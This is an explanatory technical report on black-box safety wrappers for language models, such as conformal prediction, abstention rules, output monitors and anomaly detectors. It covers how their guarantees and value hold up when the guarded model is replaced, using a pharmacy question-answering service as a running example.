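# Black-box and model-agnostic safety methods, and which of them outlasted the models they were built for

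## What a safety wrapper is, and what it means for one to keep its value

A safety wrapper is software that checks, filters or withholds the inputs and outputs of a finished machine-learning model, called the guarded model, without changing the model itself. A wrapper can be as small as one threshold (answer only when a confidence score exceeds 0.8) or as large as a second language model that reads every reply before the customer does. Because the guarded model is left unchanged, people who could never have trained it can still build and test a wrapper, and university groups have done so for a decade. Developers have replaced the guarded models many times in that period. This replacement is called model turnover, and a wrapper that worked in the paper that introduced it may or may not still work afterward.

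Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a service that answers customers' questions about medicines. The service uses a language model through an API, which lets it send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The chain switches to a newer model twice a year, which is a realistic pace. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five versions of Claude Opus as active, from 4.6 to 5.5, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Opus 4.1, whose full name carries the date August 5, 2025, stopped taking requests on August 5, 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. In June 2026 it set December 11 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, which was then ten months old. Even a buyer who doesn't want a newer model therefore has to switch every year or so, and one who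 wants the better models switches more often.

The chain can also do little to change the model it buys. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. From January 6, 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. After that, buyers of that API will mostly be limited to changing the prompt and the wrapper.

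### Four families

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. Abstention, a related method, withholds answers whose confidence scores are too low and refers those questions to a human expert, such as a pharmacist.

An output monitor is a separate classifier or language model that reads the guarded model's replies, often together with the questions, and flags or blocks some of the replies. In the pharmacy, it would block a reply explaining how to reach a fatal dose.

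An anomaly detector scores how far an input is from the inputs the service's makers had in mind. It should flag a question about sedating a horse whether or not the question is harmful.

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes the doubtful cases to one that needs more. This can make good monitoring practical for every message, though it adds no new kind of check.

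### What a wrapper needs to see

A wrapper with black-box access gets only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the output probabilities or the logits, which are the raw scores the model uses to compute those probabilities. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its inner layers produce while processing an input.

Other papers divide the levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts access to activations as grey-box and reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to fine-tune. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for incident investigators, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployment's logs, prompts and tool traces but not the weights. The narrow sense of "grey-box" is the useful one for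 wrappers, because a commercial API may well return probabilities but will almost never return activations.

Many detectors called "model-agnostic" need more than text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the score that each of 24 detectors uses to make its decision. The first five rows below draw on that list.

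| Wrapper | What it reads | Access to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | The highest class probability | Grey-box |
| Maximum logit; energy score | The logits | Grey-box |
| Mahalanobis detector | Distance of the activations from class averages | White-box |
| ReAct | Activations, with extreme values cut off | White-box |
| Reconstruction detectors | The input alone | None |
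| Text-based output monitors | Question and reply | Black-box |
| Conformal prediction, abstention | Any confidence score | Depends on the score |

Outlier exposure, from the same literature, is not in the table because it is a training method rather than a wrapper: it trains the classifier itself on extra examples of unusual inputs. Reconstruction detectors, by contrast, don't change the guarded model. They use a separate network, trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs, and flag any input it rebuilds badly. Replacing the guarded model therefore cannot break the detector. But the detector measures how unusual an input is, and a newer model may handle unusual inputs well.

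Grey-box access can disappear when a model is replaced. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error to expect from GPT-5-series models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of its text. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used logprobs to gauge confidence in classification labels got them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting output in a fixed format. These are users' reports and the behaviour has shifted between versions, but an abstention rule built on logprobs would have broken even if its statistics were sound. Black-box methods can also break. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, from the API version of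 October 21, 2026. A wrapper that samples several answers at a raised temperature and counts the disagreements can no longer set the temperature in that version.

Limited access also restricts what outsiders can learn about wrappers already in use. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a system cannot study its input and output filters separately from the rest. When the pharmacy's service declines a question, the customer cannot tell whether the model refused or a monitor intervened.

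### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, calls black-box audits model-agnostic because auditors don't have to adapt them to each system, so one standard procedure can work for many systems. When applied to wrappers, "model-agnostic" covers three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, a method is model-agnostic if its recipe applies to any model. The Mahalanobis detector is an example. For any classifier with readable activations, an engineer can run labelled data through the network, average the activations for each class, estimate their spread, and measure how far a new input lands from the nearest average. But another network has different activations, often a different number of them, so the engineer has to repeat these steps for each new network.

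A stronger claim is that the wrapper carries over after recalibration, which means refitting its threshold on fresh labelled data from the model it now guards. Suppose the pharmacy withholds every answer with a confidence below 0.8, because only 5% of the old model's answers above that threshold were wrong. The new model may give a confidence of 0.8 to answers that are wrong 15% of the time, or 0.95 to almost every answer. The procedure still works, but it needs a new threshold. Conformal prediction normally carries over after recalibration too.

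The strongest claim is that the same trained wrapper works unchanged on a new model. A classifier trained to recognise instructions for an overdose will at least run, because it reads text and the new model still produces text. Only an experiment can show whether it catches as much as before, since the new model may write longer answers, use more languages, or put the dangerous part in a table where the old one wrote a paragraph.

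Readers can easily take "model-agnostic" in an abstract as the strongest claim, even when the method needs a new labelled dataset each time the model is replaced.

### When a wrapper has kept its value

The only way to find out whether a wrapper still works on a newer model is to test it with that model inside, unless there is a proof whose conditions the new model also meets.

A wrapper can still work but no longer be needed, because the errors it caught have become rare. Scores on some safety benchmarks closely track general capability, and on those the next model avoids many of the errors the wrapper was built to catch. Other problems may grow with capability. For example, a model that is better at chemistry is more dangerous without an output monitor.

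Suppose recalibrating the wrapper for a replacement model takes 500 newly labelled answers, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to label each one. That is 25 hours of work per replacement, or 50 hours a year if the model is replaced twice, and with 60 days' notice each round has to be finished within that period. The software around the wrapper also needs checking. OpenAI advises customers to test representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. With the release of GPT-6.2, it also changed how one of its interfaces preserves the model's reasoning after a developer edits the start of a conversation, and how that interface handles top-level instructions.

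A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and published work has concentrated on the first.

### The academic agenda since 2016

Much of this research goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which framed worries about AI accidents as machine-learning research problems. One section covers distributional shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors may do the same in an office. The paper sets two goals for a model on unfamiliar data. The first is to perform well often, and the second, which wrappers mostly serve, is to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human for help.

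The chapter also warns that a wrapper relying on a trained model can fail silently when the data differ too much from that model's training data. The agenda therefore calls for better ways to detect such failures and for statistical assurances about how often they will happen. It also objects that most machine-learning systems are implicitly expected to perform well only if training and test data follow identical distributions. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds in practice, so the agenda calls for systems that perform well under weaker conditions.

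Several research communities were already working on parts of the problem. Salehi and colleagues found that anomaly detection, novelty detection, one-class classification, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which spots inputs unlike the training data, had developed largely separately despite their similar aims. The experiments needed little compute. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), published in the same year as the agenda, proposed the MSP score as a baseline. For handwritten digits, the guarded model was a network of three layers with 256 neurons each, small enough for a student to train along with its wrapper.

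Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the agenda to four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety". It focused on problems that were likely to get worse as models became more capable, or to become harder within the decade for other reasons. It included anomaly detection under monitoring, as a way to warn operators of hazards and catch new kinds of misuse. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose the problems partly to recruit researchers. A later forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote describes the paper as written for an academic audience. In remarks carried by the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks hoped that more than a third of machine-learning researchers would eventually work on safety, and argued that agendas focused only on artificial general intelligence would never attract enough of them.

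By then the guarded models had changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, through the GPT series to systems that handle text, images and video. Companies trained nearly all the large ones. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012. It called the gap between large firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide". *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the academic share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Only one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released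 in 2022 was produced solely by academic institutions.

Besiroglu and colleagues also report that academics moved towards research that needs less computing and towards pretrained models that companies had published. Wrappers fit both descriptions, so the compute divide plausibly pushed people into this work. Counts of papers by field and by computing vocabulary cannot prove this, and the 2016 agenda gave an independent reason to study the same problems. Interest in them has lasted. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems, and Yang and colleagues include uncertainty and distribution shift among the nine headings of their survey of the field.

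### AUROC, FPR95 and base rates

Hendrycks and Gimpel also helped to standardize how the field evaluates detectors. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random positive a higher score than a random negative. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request has the higher score in ten of those pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing papers but less so for running a service, where somebody has to choose one.

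FPR95 is the percentage of OOD questions an anomaly detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal questions. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. The name can mislead because normal inputs count as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted. For an output monitor, the positives are the harmful items, and a false positive is a false alarm.

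Neither measure depends on the base rate (how common the thing to be detected is), but in use the base rate can matter more than anything else. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about 91% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. At the lower base rate, it would need a false-positive rate of roughly 0.01% for half its flags to be correct. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues asked for detectors with high recall (the share of real cases caught) and few false alarms because operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore them.

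Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when base rates are very unequal, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are right. In their tests of how well MSP spots a classifier's mistakes, its AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits and 87% on a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve was instead higher for the photographs, at 62% compared with 48% for the digits, because the photograph classifier made mistakes on about 21% of images and the digit classifier on under 2%.

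Replacing the guarded model also changes the base rate of errors. Suppose the pharmacy's abstention rule catches 80% of wrong answers and holds back 10% of right ones. If the model errs on 20% of questions, 1,000 questions lead to 160 justified referrals to the pharmacist and 80 needless ones, so two in three referrals are justified. If a new model errs on only 2%, and the rule separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, it makes 16 justified referrals and 98 needless ones. The AUROC is unchanged, but the pharmacist now checks about six right answers for every wrong one.

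## Mathematical guarantees: what conformal prediction proves, and on what conditions

AUROC and FPR95 describe how a wrapper performed on one set of test data. Conformal prediction comes with a proof that a chosen error rate will also hold on new data, provided the new data resemble the old in a precise sense. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. This is useful to a pharmacy chain that switches models twice a year, because the proof applies to each new model. But the guarantee is narrower than that description suggests, and it no longer covers the old threshold once the model changes.

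### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, calibrates on labelled examples that were not used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the method in four steps. For example, a model might take a customer's description of a pill they have found and assign a probability to each of the 40 medicines the pill might be.

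1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the input badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate, so a medicine with probability 0.7 scores 0.3.
2. Collect n labelled examples that the model has not seen in training, and compute the score of the right answer for each. Here a pharmacist identifies 99 pills.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate that the chain will tolerate. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90.
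4. For a new description, return every medicine whose score is at or below the threshold.

Say the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every medicine with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.55 to ibuprofen, 0.25 to naproxen and 0.12 to aspirin, the customer sees the first two. If it gives 0.97 to ibuprofen, the customer sees only ibuprofen.

### Why the coverage holds for any model

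Coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. In this example it is 90%, which we can prove by counting ranks. The 99 calibration scores and the still unknown score of the right medicine for the new description make 100 scores. If the new description comes from the same source as the others, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th smallest (leaving ties aside). The set omits the right medicine only when the new score exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it ranks between 91st and 100th. Those are 10 of the 100 equally likely ranks, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

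For other values of n and α, the same count gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, and the set must contain every candidate to keep the guarantee. This happens with fewer than nine examples at α = 0.1, and with fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability. It assumes nothing about the model's accuracy or inner workings. The engineer only has to fix the model and the score function before looking at the calibration data.

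A bad model gives the customer larger sets. If the scores were pure noise, a set would need about 36 of the 40 medicines to contain the right one 90% of the time. Its coverage would still be valid, but the set would be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee always holds, but the score function mostly determines whether the sets are useful.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, reduces this to a single number for comparing models. The method asks a model the same question several times, ranks the answers by how often they occur, and uses the rank of the right answer as the score. The "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer was right, divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration questions. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6%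 on grade-school mathematics problems, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model reached 66.5%. These figures are very nearly the accuracy of a majority vote, so the conformal argument adds little to the number itself, but it does add a statement about how the number carries over to new questions.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. One set of 99 examples may give a threshold that is a little too low, and the service then keeps that threshold until the next recalibration. Angelopoulos and Bates explain a result of Vladimir Vovk's that, for n = 99 and α = 0.1, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, roughly the number Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, the standard deviation is about 1 point.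 At three minutes a label, 1,000 examples would take the pharmacist 50 hours.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal risk control extends the argument from missed answers to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. For an abstention rule, the loss is 1 when the service gives a wrong answer and 0 when the answer is right or withheld. The engineer picks the most permissive threshold for which (total calibration loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. The added 1 is the largest loss the new question could contribute. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers in the calibration set.

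This bounds the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. It does not bound selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the service answers. If the service answers half its questions, wrong answers to 10% of all questions make up 20% of the answers given. A proof in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) does bound the error rate among accepted replies, but it uses scores whose product equals the true probability that the reply is right. An ordinary model's confidence scores are not guaranteed to have this property.

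The unit of calibration can also be larger than one answer. An AI agent may retrieve documents and call tools before it replies, and its reply can look fine even if an earlier step failed. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore apply conformal risk control to the agent's whole run. The proof requires only that complete runs be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. The paper also shows that a rule calibrated on final answers alone does not account for accepted runs in which an earlier step failed but left no visible error in the answer.

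A wrapper may have several thresholds, or a loss that both rises and falls as a threshold increases. Learn-then-test handles these cases by testing, for each candidate setting, the null hypothesis that its error rate exceeds a tolerance ε. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses a p-value equal to the probability of seeing no more calibration errors than were observed if the true rate were exactly ε. With 99 examples and ε = 10%, four errors give a p-value of 0.025 and five give 0.061, so a setting passes at the 5% level with at most four errors. Testing ten settings requires a correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which lowers the limit to two errors.

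Conformal risk control would have accepted nine errors on the same data. The stricter test guarantees that, with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen setting's error rate is at most 10%. This is stronger than the guarantee from conformal risk control, which bounds only the average over such draws. If no setting passes, the method returns none, which means the data do not support the target.

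### Guarantees for generated text

A computer can score all 40 candidate answers in the pill example, but a language model can produce an unlimited number of replies, many of them acceptable and worded differently. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate the sampling process. Their method repeatedly draws a reply from the model, discards it if it is too similar to an earlier one or its estimated quality is too low, and otherwise adds it to a set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. Learn-then-test chooses the thresholds for similarity, quality and set confidence so that the set contains at least one acceptable reply at the required rate.

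The method needs more samples when the model is worse. If each sample were independently acceptable with probability 0.5, four samples would be enough to include an acceptable one at least 90% of the time. At a probability of 0.2, it would take 11. Real samples are not independent and nobody knows the probability, so the method needs calibration.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using a different language model for each and at most 20 samples per input. Over 100 trials, the average error rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, scoring samples by the model's own likelihoods gave sets that were, averaged over error levels, less than half the size of those from simply keeping the first few samples. Keeping the first few samples works with black-box access, but the likelihood scores need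 grey-box access. The abstract nevertheless describes the method as suitable for any API that supports sampling.

A set of alternative replies is awkward when each reply is a page long. Mohri and Hashimoto instead remove doubtful claims from a single reply, so that what remains is factual with a guaranteed probability. For each of 99 calibration replies, somebody labels every claim as true or false, and the engineer records the highest confidence score among the false ones. The 90th smallest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold, and the wrapper deletes every claim in a new reply that scores at or below it. By the same rank argument as before, there is a 90% probability that every false claim in the new reply scores at or below the threshold and is deleted. If the confidence score is poor at separating true claims from false ones, the customer also loses many true claims, and in the worst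 case the reply comes out empty.

Both approaches need a confidence score, and many APIs no longer supply probabilities to build one from. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) built theirs from text alone. They calculate that estimating a reply's probability by counting how often it occurs would take 9,604 samples for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction only needs scores that rank the answers well, so they take a modest number of samples, such as 30, and combine three quantities into a score where lower means more confident. The score falls as a reply occurs more often and as its meaning gets closer to that of the most frequent reply, and it rises with the entropy of the samples, a measure of how widely they scatter. Similarity of meaning and entropy help to separate replies that occurred equally often.

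Su and colleagues ran open models, including Llama-2-13b, as if only the text were available, and compared their method with others that used logits. On TriviaQA, with a 20% error target, their method had 80.1% coverage and an average set of 2.19 answers, compared with 2.25 for standard split conformal prediction and 2.29 for the method of Quach and colleagues. On WebQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the result depended on the error target. Su and colleagues' method needed more answers than Quach and colleagues' at 35% (5.33 compared with 4.54) but fewer at 45% (1.60 compared with 1.81). Losing access to the logits therefore did little harm to performance in these tests. Mouzouni claims in a preprint to be the first to offer formal conformal guarantees without model internals, but Su and colleagues had done so two years earlier.

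Su and colleagues set loose error targets, starting at 20% on TriviaQA and 35% on WebQuestions. Sampling methods cannot always meet a stricter target such as 5%, because if the right answer never appears among the samples, no threshold can put it in the set. Su and colleagues give such cases an infinite score. With a fixed list of 40 medicines, even a bad model can meet the target by returning more of them, but free text has no complete list of answers to draw from. Mouzouni reports the same pattern, with coverage falling short only by the share of questions the model could not solve at all. A better model makes stricter guarantees possible, so this is one of the few wrappers that should gain as models are replaced.

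### Coverage on average, not for each customer

Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's customers write in English and 10% in Spanish. A wrapper that always includes the right medicine for the first group and never for the second has the 90% coverage that the proof requires. Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar example to distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over everyone, from conditional coverage, which would hold for every input.

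If the groups are known, the remedy is to calibrate each one separately, which requires a calibration set for each. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible input, under all data distributions, while keeping its prediction sets usefully small. This is because, if inputs vary continuously, the exact same input almost never occurs twice, so the calibration data cannot rule out an unexpected right answer for a given input. A method that guarantees coverage for that input must therefore include nearly every possible answer.

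Barber and colleagues examined a weaker target, 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, without naming the groups beforehand. A crude way to reach it is to require 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better. Protecting groups that aren't named in advance therefore requires much larger prediction sets for all inputs.

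### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when the mix of questions differs from the mix in the calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Their method weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were at calibration. If questions about children's doses rise from 10% of traffic to 40%, each example about children gets a weight of 4 and every other example gets a weight of 2/3.

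The weights have to be correct, and in practice someone has to estimate them. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which Opoku and Banahene track as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the weights above, 100 calibration examples have an effective sample size of 50, so half of the pharmacist's labelling is in effect lost.

Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption about the data altogether. Their method adjusts α after every question. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, it lowers the working α by 0.0045 after each miss, which enlarges the next sets, and raises it by 0.0005 after each hit. However the inputs or the model change, the miss rate over T questions stays within about 181/T of 10%, which is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 questions.

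This guarantee holds even if the model is replaced without notice, but only over the long run, so the misses may cluster just after the switch. The method must also be given the right answer to each question afterwards. A weather forecaster has it the next day, but in the pharmacy, labelling 10,000 answers at three minutes each would take 500 hours.

Conformal guarantees are even harder to obtain for systems that revise their own drafts. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers loops in which a model generates a draft, a checker scores it, and the model tries again. Each score depends on earlier rounds, so the scores generally can't be assumed to be exchangeable with a calibration set. Repeated checking also increases the chance that a bad draft will pass. If the system cannot solve a task, but each round has at least a 5% chance of passing a draft anyway, the chance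 of a false release within 20 rounds is at least 63%.

The wrapper compares each score with a pool of earlier failures that had scored well, and it releases a draft only once enough evidence has accumulated over the rounds. This limits the chance of releasing a draft on a task the system can't do. Instead of exchangeability, this guarantee requires that the failures in the pool look at least as convincing as future ones.

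### When the guarded model changes

Replacing the guarded model can void the guarantee even if customers ask the same questions as before. The nonconformity score is a function of the model's output, so the next question is scored by a different function from the one that produced the 99 stored scores. The proof requires the new score to be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and there is no longer a reason to assume that it is.

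Suppose the new model always gives 0.99 to its first choice and is right 80% of the time. Under the old threshold, which admits medicines with a probability of at least 0.15, every set contains only the first choice, and coverage drops to 80%. A very cautious new model could produce sets that are too large or, if it spreads its probabilities thinly enough, empty. The proof gives no bound on these effects, and only experiments can show how much real updates reduce coverage.

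Recalibration restores the guarantee, because the rank argument applies to the new model's scores. For the overconfident model, the threshold would rise above 0.99, and the sets would start to include medicines that the model gives a probability of less than 1%.

How much work recalibration takes depends on what the labels describe. The pharmacist's identification of a pill doesn't depend on any model, so the same 99 labels can be reused for the next one, and recalibration takes 99 queries. This works only if the questions are still typical of current traffic and the new model hasn't trained on them. If it had, it would do better on the calibration set than on new questions, and the threshold would come out too low. A method that filters the claims in a reply takes far more work to maintain, because the new model writes new replies with new claims that somebody has to check. With Cho and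 Sun's wrapper, an update likewise means rebuilding the pool of failures, while the release rule stays the same.

### Whose definition of "correct"?

Every guarantee so far concerns a label, and the label may be a poor stand-in for what the user cares about. In Quach and colleagues' news experiment, a summary counted as acceptable if its word overlap with a human-written one reached 0.35 on a standard measure. For the X-ray reports, a second model extracted 14 findings from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and all of them had to match. The proofs cover these criteria, but not whether a summary misleads its reader or whether a doctor would sign the report.

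If the pharmacy's calibration set counts a reply as correct when it agrees with the package leaflet, a reply that agrees with the leaflet but is dangerous for a particular patient counts as a success. The guarantee also treats all errors alike unless the loss gives them different weights, so the permitted 10% could include the fatal ones. Users who search for inputs that defeat the system are not exchangeable with ordinary customers.

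Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how much the choice of label matters for text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a database query. The usual test runs the generated query and a reference query on the benchmark's database and compares the results. This test is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance. A stricter test suite runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires the results to match on all of them.

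The experiment covered 508 questions and four models specialised in SQL. Each model produced 50 queries per question, the system grouped the queries that returned the same result, and the share in the largest group served as the confidence score. Conformal risk control then used half the questions to set an abstention threshold at α = 0.10. On the other half, the risk measured by the lenient labels was close to 10%, as the theorem predicts. The risk was between 2.73 and 10.23 percentage points higher when the same systems, at the same thresholds, were measured by the stricter suite. Five other confidence scores produced gaps in a similar range, so a better score would not have solved the problem.

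For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged every distinct answer from one run, without seeing either set of labels. The table gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, according to each source of labels.

| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own database (used for calibration) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Stricter test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

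If the experts are right, the true risk was about twice the nominal figure. The stricter labels would not have been a reliable precaution either, since they gave a lower figure than the experts for one model and a higher figure for the other. Some of the strictness came from faults in the benchmark. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the number counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

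The expert comparison of risk levels was not part of the registered plan. The study also covers only one family of benchmarks and models from two related lineages, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. But the mechanism doesn't depend on SQL, because the theorem controls whatever loss the labels define, and nothing in the lenient labels showed that anything was wrong.

Labels can also distort the choice among confidence scores. In all 16 combinations of four agreement-based scores and four models, a score looked better when the same database test both formed its groups and supplied the labels. For XiYan-32B, grouping queries by the stricter suite appeared to improve AUROC by 8.3 points under the suite's own labels, but by only 1.5 points under the experts' labels, a gain that could be chance. For Kwai-32B, 7.0 of the 9.2 points remained under the experts' labels. A team that recalibrates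 with the same automatic labels after each model replacement would repeat the same error every time, while its reported risk stayed near 10%.

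## Benchmark experiments on abstention: when a system should decline to answer

A conformal threshold can hold the error rate to its target with any confidence score, but a poor score makes the system withhold far more answers. Most experiments on abstention therefore compare confidence scores.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining for machines that read printed characters in 1957, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions. Suppose a wrong answer costs a pharmacy 20 times as much as referring the question to the pharmacist. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 20(1 − p) on average, compared with 1 for a referral, so the system should answer only when p is at least 95%. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same answer rate.

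A language model's confidence scores are seldom accurate probabilities. But the decision to abstain depends mainly on how the scores rank the questions. If they give the same ranking as the true probabilities, a different threshold will produce the same decisions. Researchers therefore vary the threshold and plot selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, against the answer rate. Suppose a system ranks ten questions from most to least confident and gets the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong. If it answers only the first four, its selective risk is zero at an answer rate of 40%. At 70% the risk is one in seven, or 14%, and at 100% it is the model's base error rate of 30%. The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all answer rates, so a smaller area is better.

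### The least abstention that any method needs

Let μ be the base error, α the target for selective risk, and r the share of questions that the system withholds. The best conceivable score withholds only wrong answers. The system then answers a share 1 − r of the questions, and a share μ − r of all questions still get a wrong answer. The target requires (μ − r)/(1 − r) ≤ α, which rearranges to

r ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

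If the pharmacy's model errs on 30% of questions and the target is 10% among those it answers, the wrapper must withhold at least 0.20/0.90 of the answers, or about 22%, even if its score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. With a newer model that errs on 12%, the minimum is 0.02/0.90, or about 2%. Out of 1,000 questions, the newer model therefore reduces the pharmacist's minimum workload from about 222 referrals to about 22. The reduction is smaller if the chain also tightens its target. At a target of 1%, the newer model must still abstain on at least 11% of questions.

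### Scores that decide when to abstain

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer itself, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave each token. It needs grey-box access and only one reply. But the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, which gives each wording a low score.

Stated confidence needs only black-box access, because the wrapper asks the model for a percentage. To compute a related score, P(True), the wrapper shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Reading that probability normally requires grey-box access.

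Agreement scores are also black-box. The wrapper sends the model the same question several times and measures how alike the answers are. One such score, Deg, is based on the average similarity between pairs of answers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The wrapper samples ten answers, and a smaller language model groups those that imply each other into clusters. The wrapper adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales these totals to sum to one, and computes the entropy −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of cluster k. The original version needs grey-box access to get the probabilities. A black-box version, called discrete semantic entropy, instead uses the fraction of samples in each cluster.

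For example, a customer might ask how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day without a prescription. Seven of the ten sampled answers are "1,200 mg", "1.2 g" or "six 200 mg tablets", which are the same dose. Two are 2,400 mg and one is 3,200 mg. The clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. The service answers when the entropy is below its threshold.

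The method works about as well without the probabilities. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested both versions on six open models and five sets of questions. The average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 78% and 82%, and the two versions agreed to the nearest percentage point for every model.

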